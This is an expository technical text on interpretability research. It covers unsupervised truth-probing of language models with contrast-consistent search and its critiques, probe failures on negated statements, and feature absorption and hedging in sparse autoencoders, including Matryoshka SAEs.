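Gangloff's truth probe learned from statements that someone had already labelled true or false. People can't supply such labels for questions they can't answer, and the labels they do supply contain their mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a search that uses logic instead of labels. Exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true, so Burns and colleagues look for a direction on which the two receive probabilities that sum to one. They argue that few features of a language model other than truth are likely to behave this way.

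In most comparisons of concepts, a relation that holds by definition is a confound, but this method uses one as its search criterion. It can work only if little besides truth satisfies that criterion.

### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" Each question $q$ becomes a pair of texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". Burns and colleagues run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token. Texts that end in "Yes" differ from texts that end in "No" regardless of which answer is correct, so the researchers subtract each group's mean activation from the activations in that group.

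They then train a linear probe whose output $p$ lies between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term penalises a pair in which neither probability is near zero. Negation leaves the "both" and "neither" cells of the four-cell table empty, and the loss is higher for those cells. It is 2 when both texts get 1, 1 when both get 0, and 0 when one gets 1 and the other gets 0. When both get 0.5, it is 0.25.

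The probe's answer to a question is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings on the test set and kept the better one. As a result, the reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. The averages exclude T0 because it had trained on most of the test datasets. For the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

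A direction found on one task usually worked on others, even when the answers were "positive" and "negative" instead of "yes" and "no". When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This could mean that the model has knowledge it does not output, or the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual, since Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model.

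In a forum post, Hänni generalises the idea by proposing to write down the logical relations that a concept must satisfy, then search the model for features that satisfy them. A truth direction might also have to satisfy modus ponens (if A is true and A implies B, then B is true) or the laws of probability.

### Any yes-or-no property reaches zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. Let $h$ be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Define a probe by

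$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The consistency term is then $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term is $\min\{h, 1-h\}^2$, which is also 0 because either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. The loss is as low as it can be, and the probe's answer to each question is $\tfrac12[h + 1 - (1-h)] = h$.

For example, let the property be "the question is about an animal".

| Question | Correct answer | About an animal | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Loss |
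|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Are spiders insects? | no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is gold a metal? | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This probe classifies spiders as insects and gold as not a metal, yet it has the same loss as a probe that gets all three questions right. A probe can answer three yes-or-no questions in eight ways, and all eight have zero loss.

Trained probes never quite output 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version for probes with any loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired property, they replace both probabilities with their complements, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence term measures how close the probabilities are to 0 but not to 1, so they replace it with the square of the smallest value among the two probabilities and their complements,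 which is 0.01 in both cases. Under this modified loss, for any trained probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a linear probe might be unable to express them, or training might not find them. Requiring the probe to be linear excludes few of them on the training questions. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) note in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that researchers often have fewer texts than the activations have dimensions, and a linear probe can then fit almost any split that puts some questions on each side. Testing on new questions excludes more of them, because a direction fitted to an arbitrary split will not predict that split outside the training set. The remaining rivals are properties that the model itself represents. The argument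 of Burns and colleagues thus becomes an empirical claim about how many such properties there are and how prominent they are.

Adding more rules of logic excludes some candidates but still does not identify a representation of truth. Logic determines whether "A and B" is true once the truth values of A and B are given, but it does not determine those values. Three logically independent statements have eight possible combinations of truth values, and each combination gives a consistent set of truth values for every compound statement built from them. The beliefs of any consistent person, real or fictional, would therefore satisfy the rules. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, similarly argue that even the full axioms of probability would rule out some alternatives but would not single out truth. Hänni sees the same limitation in a proposed search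 for a model's preferences, because the expected value of any random quantity satisfies the axioms that are supposed to identify utility.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues then looked for rivals in practice, using Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, all from 2022 or earlier. Besides CCS, they tried two standard methods that also need no labels: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and k-means, which sorts data into clusters. They trained 50 probes per method from different random starting points.

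Farquhar and colleagues took prompts about whether a film review was positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half and "Shed" to the rest. In Chinchilla, PCA, k-means and CCS had all recovered the sentiment from the original prompts. With the extra words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, as did a substantial number of the CCS probes, some perfectly.

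This result is surprising because both texts in a pair end with the same word. If the model only added a "Banana" feature to the activation, that feature would cancel when a method compares the two texts. The methods can find the word only if the model also encodes the combination of "positive" and "Banana", beyond its features for each word. Chinchilla evidently encoded such combinations prominently. Features that obey the rule of negation therefore need not be rare, even if many of them are combinations that no one would think to name.

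A more realistic experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies and stated, at random, that she thinks the review is positive or negative. The three methods then predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment poorly. T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similar pattern, but only when the prompt stated Alice's opinion five times in different wordings. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may represent only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt match, rather than Alice's opinion. Either feature obeys the rule of negation, because if "positive" agrees with Alice, "negative" does not.

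In another version, the prompt said that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but it didn't include her answer to the question. Almost half of the CCS probes in Chinchilla predicted her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right topic.

The outcome depended on the model and the dataset. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other models, and on a topic-classification dataset the correct answer remained more prominent in Chinchilla than the random word. Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still readable from the activations, but nothing in the unlabelled search favoured them. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in stronger models, because representing what various people believe helps predict what they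 write.

### Consistency that the pairs already guarantee

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency term in CCS has little effect. Burns and colleagues had already tried a method without that term, which runs PCA on the differences between the two activations of each pair and classifies each question by the sign of its score. It reached 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods also agree on individual questions more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would.

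PCA on differences is not really free of the consistency assumption. Swapping the two texts of a pair reverses the sign of their difference, so any direction, even a random one, gives opposite verdicts on "yes" and "no". CCS does the same when it averages $p(x^+)$ with $1 - p(x^-)$. The verdicts are consistent because of how the methods use the pairs, so treating that consistency as evidence about the model would be an instance of the entailment confound.

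Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA 30b, pairing affirmative statements with their negations. Four layers from the end, the loss fell to 0.003, but accuracy was only 57%. The probe assigned an average probability of 0.990 to affirmative statements and 0.012 to negated ones, so it had mostly learned to detect negation.

Subtracting the group means was supposed to prevent this, and for a linear probe it largely does, because it gives both groups the same average score before the conversion to a probability. But the probes behind these figures had a hidden layer of 100 units, and a nonlinear probe can still separate the groups by other differences, such as their spread. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that removing the most prominent difference leaves the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge either.

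### A direction that reverses on "not"

Labels constrain a probe's answers only on the statements in the training set. Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt a labelled truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell, training it on affirmative statements about topics such as animals and cities. At the same layer of LLaMA 30b, it classified 82% of scientific facts correctly but only 37% of negated ones. They then added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 57%.

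A probe that detected statements that are "true and contain no negation" would classify every negated statement as false and score about 50%, while one that ignored the word "not" would score about 18%. The observed 37% is between the two, which suggests that the probe's output depended partly on what the sentence would mean without "not".

To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs statements of four kinds:

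| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | Paris is in France | Paris is in Australia |
| Negated | Paris is not in Australia | Paris is not in France |

The affirmed row alone cannot separate truth from association, because a statement in that row is true exactly when its two place names belong together. This equivalence holds in the data but not by definition. The negated row supplies the missing combinations, which are true statements whose place names don't belong together and false statements whose place names do. Red squares do much the same for a classifier that has seen only red triangles.

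Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler used this design in 2024 to explain why truth probes fail on negations. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, sets out the calculation. Write $AT$, $AF$, $NT$ and $NF$ for the mean activations on affirmed-true, affirmed-false, negated-true and negated-false statements. There is one truth direction for each row of the table:

$$t_A = AT - AF, \qquad t_N = NT - NF$$

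The general truth direction $t_G$ is proportional to their sum, and the polarity direction $t_P$ is proportional to their difference:

$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N, \qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N$$

The name "polarity direction" is slightly misleading. $t_P$ is proportional to $(AT + NF) - (AF + NT)$, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" fall on one side, and the two corresponding statements about Australia fall on the other. The side a sentence falls on depends on whether it would be true once any "not" is removed, rather than on whether it contains "not". The association between "Paris" and "France" in ordinary text could be enough to produce this direction.

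A small model shows when a probe will reverse. Let $g$ and $k$ be orthogonal vectors for general truth and for this association, and suppose the four means are

$$AT = g + k, \quad AF = -g - k, \quad NT = g - k, \quad NF = -g + k$$

Then $t_A = 2(g+k)$ and $t_N = 2(g-k)$, and the cosine between them is

$$\cos(t_A, t_N) = \frac{\|g\|^2 - \|k\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + \|k\|^2}$$

A probe trained along $t_A$ generalizes to negated statements if $g$ is longer than $k$, and swaps true and false on them if $k$ is longer. If $g$ and $k$ are equally long, the probe does no better than guessing on negated statements, even though the model represents truth.

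Vicidomini measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction learned from affirmed statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmed statements and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements, so the activations did contain information about their truth. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415, which in the small model would make the squared length of $k$ about 2.4 times that of $g$.

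Vicidomini also searched without labels for the main direction of difference between true and false statements, using pairs from both rows of the table. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and 0.157 with the general truth direction. The small model predicts this too, because differences of the form $g+k$ and $g-k$ vary most along whichever vector is longer. As in Farquhar and colleagues' work, the unlabelled search found the most prominent feature, which here was an association that negation should overturn.

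### How transfer depends on the model and the layer

Levinstein and Herrmann attributed the failure on negations to the probes, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the problem lies in the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
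|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, although the standard is low because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a transfer. Bao and colleagues also repeated the probing on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The probes' AUROC on statements about animals was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. This shows that the probes did not create the direction themselves, but it does not distinguish truth from word association, since a model learns both in training.

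The choice of layer complicates the comparison between models. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified new statements of that kind almost perfectly. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

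Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more and the polarity direction was fading. The small model requires this pattern, with $k$ longer at first and $g$ longer later. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture Bürger and colleagues drew from layer 12 captured a transition rather than a permanent arrangement.

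Bao and colleagues also probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, close to where the two directions balance, so mixed results across topics are to be expected. Their finding that capability matters may still be right, but a failure at one layer does not show that a model lacks a consistent truth direction.

Other work also suggests that models process negation partway through the network. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the correct answer in only 45% to 58% of negated prompts, compared with 92% to 97% of the corresponding positive ones. Yet inserting the negation moved the odds in the right direction in at least 95% of cases. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Zhou and colleagues traced this pattern to middle layers that build a representation of the whole phrase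 "not Y", and to later attention layers that favour words associated with Y. Largely disabling those attention layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69% across the six models. A model can therefore process negation better internally than its output suggests.

A direction that passes the negation test can still fail on other kinds of statements. At layer 25, the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on simple city statements worked on negations and on statements joined by "and", but much less well on statements that required counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on those counting statements reached 0.82, so the model had information about their truth. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple city statement also made the learned direction almost orthogonal to the one found without the question.

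The best evidence of something more general comes from a probe trained only on one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52". Again at layer 25, it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and joined statements about cities, which implies at least 0.88 on the negated ones. Associations between place names cannot explain this, because the equations contain no place names. Some direction in that layer seems to separate correct from incorrect text across quite different subjects.

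### Premises that should and should not matter

Schouten and colleagues test a kind of consistency that the pairs do not supply. They place a premise before a hypothesis and check whether the probe's verdict on the hypothesis changes as it should. In one dataset the hypotheses are answers to school science questions, and the prompt calls each premise either "correct" or "incorrect". For a labelled linear probe on Llama2-7b, the average probabilities of hypotheses that follow from their premises were:

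| Premises | Probe trained on texts without premises | Probe trained on texts with premises |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |

A model can coherently treat a premise that the prompt calls incorrect in two ways. If it accepts what the prompt asserts, it should not become more confident in the hypothesis, so the last row should be at most 0.50. If it relies on its own judgement of the premise, it should ignore the label, so the last two rows should be equal. The averages fall between these policies, and Schouten and colleagues count this as no worse than following either one.

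The probes fail more clearly when the premises are irrelevant. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters, the output of the probe trained without premises shifted about as much as it had with the real ones. For the probe trained with premises, the shift was about half as large as with the real ones. Unrelated sentences had similar effects. Random characters are not evidence about a science question, so these probes respond to something besides truth, even though their accuracy is 93% and 96%.

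Another experiment suggests that Llama2-13b uses these directions. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of correct premises towards "false", hypotheses that followed from the premises became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and hypotheses that contradicted them became more probable.

### What negation can rule out

The rule of negation does exclude an important alternative, that a probe follows the association $k$ rather than general truth $g$. In the small model, "Paris is in France" has the activation $g + k$ and "Paris is not in France" has $-g + k$. Subtracting the second from the first cancels $k$ and leaves $2g$. A probe that followed $k$ would classify both statements the same way and have a high loss. The reversals that Vicidomini and Poulis and colleagues found are failures of this test, and they are good grounds for denying that those directions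 represent truth.

Any direction that is supposed to track truth across affirmed and negated statements must therefore pass this test. The test is less suitable for finding a record of what the model itself believes. If a model misjudges negated statements, an accurate record of its judgements will sometimes be inconsistent, and a search that requires consistency will miss it.

Passing the test is not enough to identify truth, because "agrees with Alice" also passes it. Statements that Alice is wrong about would distinguish truth from agreement with Alice, but a researcher has to know some of the answers to choose them. This again requires labels, which CCS was meant to avoid.

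## Why sparse autoencoders hide a general concept behind a specific one

Sparse autoencoders and contrast-consistent search both work without labels, but only the sparse autoencoder's training loss favours one solution for related concepts. In that solution, called feature absorption, the "mammal" latent does not activate on dogs. Chanin and colleagues coined the term, but *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it differently, for a parent concept and its children collapsing into one shared direction.

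### Why one merged latent is cheaper than two

Suppose again that a network has orthogonal unit vectors $p$ for "mammal" and $c$ for "dog", so that a dog produces $p + c$ and any other mammal produces $p$. Let 25% of inputs be mammals and 5% be dogs. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct these activations perfectly in at least two ways.

With separate latents, one writes $p$ and the other writes $c$. Both fire at strength 1 on a dog.

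A merged "dog" latent writes the unit vector $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$ on a dog. This output already includes the mammal direction $p$, so the "mammal" latent must stay off on dogs. Its encoder can do this by reading $p - c$, which gives 1 on other mammals and 1 − 1 = 0 on dogs.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, separate | L1 cost, separate | Active latents, merged | L1 cost, merged |
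|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Other mammal | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.271 |

The sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' strengths (their L1 norm). Merging lowers this sum by about 10% without harming reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption. They set the "mammal" encoder to $p - \delta c$ and the "dog" decoder to $c + \delta p$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the sparsity penalty for a dog is $2 - \delta$. Their proof lets the merged decoder grow longer than 1, so the average penalty falls to 0.25. If we hold its length at 1, the penalty for a dog is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ increases. Full absorption therefore minimizes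 the penalty in either case.

Merging the mammal direction into the dog latent adds no reconstruction error only because every dog is a mammal. If some dogs were not mammals, the merged latent would add the mammal direction to their reconstructions too, and the error would rise.

### Absorption when the true features are known

To check that training finds this solution, Chanin and colleagues made artificial activations from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. One feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly.

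They then made one of the rarer features occur only alongside the common one, without changing its overall rate of 5%. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent output the sum of the two feature directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features perfectly.

The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in less regular data. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, its latent fired at 0.22 on an input with both features at strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength was 0.75. The pattern also appeared without strict entailment. When the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 on inputs with both.

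Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs, so the average number of active latents per input is fixed. Merging two latents allows a third to be active within that limit, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

Spelling is convenient for finding absorption in a real model because the answers are certain. The token "short" starts with S by definition, so "starts with S" is a parent and "short" is one of its children. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed words with their first letters, and left the model to supply the first letter of the last word. They analysed the activation at that word with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

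In an SAE on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of S words it finds, is 0.81. It fires on most S words but not on "short", although a linear probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

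Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

Chanin and colleagues then set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had an effect above 6, while the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5. Latent 1085 presumably carries other information about the word too, so they removed the S probe direction from it and repeated the ablation. Its effect almost vanished, so on this token the model's answer depends on the part of latent 1085 that lies along the S direction.

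### How often it happens

The absorption rate extends this test to all 26 letters. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They find the latents that best detect the letter, starting with one and adding another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for feature splitting, such as separate latents for capital and lowercase L.
2. They collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
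3. They estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The rate is conservative because it misses tokens on which the main latent fires weakly and tokens on which several latents share the absorbed direction. It can be measured only up to layer 17 in Gemma-2-2B, because after that the model has moved the spelling information to the position where it predicts the answer.

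Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token. Width probably matters because a wider SAE has room for more latents like 1085, each of which can take over one more child.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, replaced the yes-or-no count with a fraction. Let $A$ be the amount of the probe direction that other latents write on a token, and $M$ the amount that the letter's main latents write. If the main latents account for less of the direction than the activation contains, the token's score is

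$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is 0. The final score averages over the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, so the denominator is much the same as before. This version captures partial absorption and works at any layer, but it no longer checks whether the absorbing latents affect the model's answer. Its default settings also count every active latent with a positive projection onto the probe, however small. Dozens of latents are active on a typical token and some will project positively by chance, so even an SAE without absorption would probably score above 0.

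Karvonen and colleagues compared seven SAE designs with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption grew with width in all of them, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design described below. It also grew with width in Gemma Scope SAEs of 16,000 to 1 million latents, for both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Over the same range, reconstruction and automated ratings of the latents' interpretability both improved. A researcher who chose an SAE by those two scores would tend to choose one with more absorption.

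*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with the SAEBench tests on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, about 40 of them active per token, had an absorption rate of 0.49. This rate includes partial absorption, so the letter latents were not necessarily inactive on half the tokens.

Allowing more active latents reduces absorption but also makes the latents less precise. Chanin and colleagues found that letter latents in very sparse SAEs missed many cases but were usually correct when they fired. In less sparse SAEs, they caught more cases but produced more false positives. No SAE they tested matched the linear probe.

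### Inclusion that looks like exclusion

In the example with mammals and dogs, full absorption changes the four-cell table:

| | Dog and mammal | Dog only | Mammal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present in the input | 5% | 0% | 20% | 75% |
| Latents active in the SAE | 0% | 5% | 20% | 75% |

The top row shows the pattern of a subset, like crows and birds, while the bottom row shows the pattern of disjoint concepts, like cats and dogs. The correlation between "dog" and "mammal" is 0.40, but the correlation between their latents is −0.11. A researcher who studied only which latents fire together would conclude that the model treats the two concepts as alternatives.

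The decoder directions are also misleading. The "mammal" latent writes $p$ and the "dog" latent writes $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, so their cosine is 0.71, although the network's own features are orthogonal. In the entailment confound, researchers credit the model with a pattern that comes from the definitions, whereas here the SAE removes a pattern that the definitions guarantee. The fact that two latents never fire together is therefore not evidence that the model failed to learn the relation.

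Absorption also undermines claims that a latent detects every case of a concept. The "mammal" latent in the example fires only on mammals, but it misses 5 of every 25. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, and all of those texts would support the label "mammal". Automated ratings are also likely to miss these failures. In SAEBench, a language model writes a description of each latent and then predicts which of 14 texts activate it. Four of the texts are chosen because they activate the latent and the other ten are random, so the test will rarely include a text about a dog on which the latent should fire but doesn't.

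The missed fifth of mammals consists of all the dogs, so the measured miss rate depends on the share of dogs in the test set, from zero with no dogs to 100% with only dogs. This matters most when a latent is used as an alarm, because a latent for deception could fail to activate on exactly the kind of deception that is common enough to have its own latent.

Interventions can fail on the same inputs. Switching off the "mammal" latent has no effect on text about dogs, because that latent is already off. When Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma reported by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's, the edit worked completely on some tokens and not at all on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, but they did not test whether it was the cause.

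### Feature hedging in SAEs that are too narrow

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that narrow SAEs mix related features together, so a narrow SAE is not necessarily safer, even if wide ones have more absorption.

Suppose the SAE has only one latent for the mammals and dogs above. Ideally it would represent "mammal" and ignore "dog". Let its encoder and decoder both be the unit vector $\cos\theta\, p + \sin\theta\, c$. The expected squared error is then

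$$0.30 - 0.20\cos^2\theta - 0.05(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

A latent that represents only "mammal" ($\theta = 0$) has an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when the "dog" component is 0.24 times as large as the "mammal" component. When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, the latent's child component was about a quarter as large as its parent component.

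The mixed latent fires at 1.20 on dogs and 0.97 on other mammals. Absorption would have made it weaker on dogs.

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents available | one for the parent and one for the child | none for the child |
| Part of the loss responsible | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Relation between the concepts | entailment, or close to it | any correlation |
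| Parent's latent on cases of the child | silent or weak | stronger than usual |
| Gets worse when the SAE is | wider | narrower |

Entailment makes hedging harder to prevent. In the toy experiments, a strong sparsity penalty removed hedging between features that were only positively correlated, because a latent that mixed in a second feature sometimes fired when only that feature was present, and the penalty discouraged these extra activations. The penalty could not remove hedging between a parent such as "mammal" and a child such as "dog". The child never appears without the parent, so adding a "dog" component to the "mammal" latent never makes it fire on additional inputs. The penalty also did not help when two features tended to exclude each other, in which case the latent for one acquired a negative component of the other.

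To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones. They subtracted the movement along random directions and compared the result with that for a copy of the SAE trained on the same data without the new latents. Hedging was most severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but still present at 65,536. In one case, an older latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that links a page to style sheets and other files, lost the part of its direction that matched a new latent for style sheets in web pages.

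### Matryoshka SAEs

The main remedy for absorption takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first $m$ latents each time. Training adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{m} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2$$

Bussmann and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct its input from the first 2,048 latents, and also from the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536. The smallest group has to reconstruct the input well without the other latents, so it tends to learn general concepts.

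Suppose that group contains the "mammal" latent but not the "dog" latent. If the "mammal" latent doesn't fire on a dog, the group reconstructs none of $p + c$ and has a squared error of 2. If it fires, the error is 1. Absorption would therefore add 1 to the loss for every dog, far more than it would take off the sparsity penalty at a weight such as the 0.00003 in the four-feature experiment.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active latents per token, the results were:

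| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The low Matryoshka figure also suggests that chance projections contribute little to the absorption score at this sparsity. Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer. In a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not fire on "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-word latent that also fired on "Lily".

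Matryoshka SAEs also led on two SAEBench tests of whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others alone, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found both tests unreliable. When the tests removed 500 latents, scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin did not audit the absorption score, so his findings don't affect that result, but Matryoshka SAEs were designed to improve that score.

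Tests on artificial data provide independent support. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained five SAE designs on activations they built from 16,384 known features, 10,880 of which belonged to hierarchies. Matryoshka SAEs came closest to the true directions and most accurately detected when features were present, despite poor reconstruction. No design recovered the features perfectly.

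A more basic problem is hedging. The smallest group of latents is in effect a narrow SAE, and if it has only a "mammal" latent to represent dogs, it can reduce its error by mixing some of the "dog" direction into that latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the two errors can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave nearly perfect latents.

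In Gemma-2-2B, they made each group's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger one. This improved feature splitting and the accuracy of probes built on a few latents, compared with standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, and kept absorption low. But the right weight depends on the features involved, and they show that a single weight cannot always cancel both errors.

### Whether the fault lies in the SAE or in the model

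An SAE can produce absorption on its own. The four-feature experiment used no language model, and every input with the child contained the parent's direction at full strength. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term therefore has no necessary connection to how the model works.

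The evidence from Gemma mostly supports this. On the word "short", the S direction is present in the activation and affects the answer, so the model has kept the general concept. Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with the same data in the same order, and changing the SAE's design cut absorption by about nine tenths. Since the model didn't change, most of the 0.49 absorption must depend on the SAE.

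However, the absorption rate could not easily have detected absorption in the model itself, because it includes only tokens that the probe classifies correctly. If Gemma stopped representing "starts with S" on some words, the probe would tend to fail on them and they would drop out of the calculation. The rate measures the information the SAE loses even though the model still represents it, and provides little evidence about whether models also absorb general concepts.

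A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model has a single feature for the parent concept. Gemma might have several finer features, such as one for words that start with "sh" and another for words that start with "st", and the probe could combine them into one direction. A latent that misses some S words would then be partly accurate about the model. The ablation on "short" is some evidence against this, because the answer depended on the shared S direction, but Chanin and colleagues report removing the probe direction for only one token.

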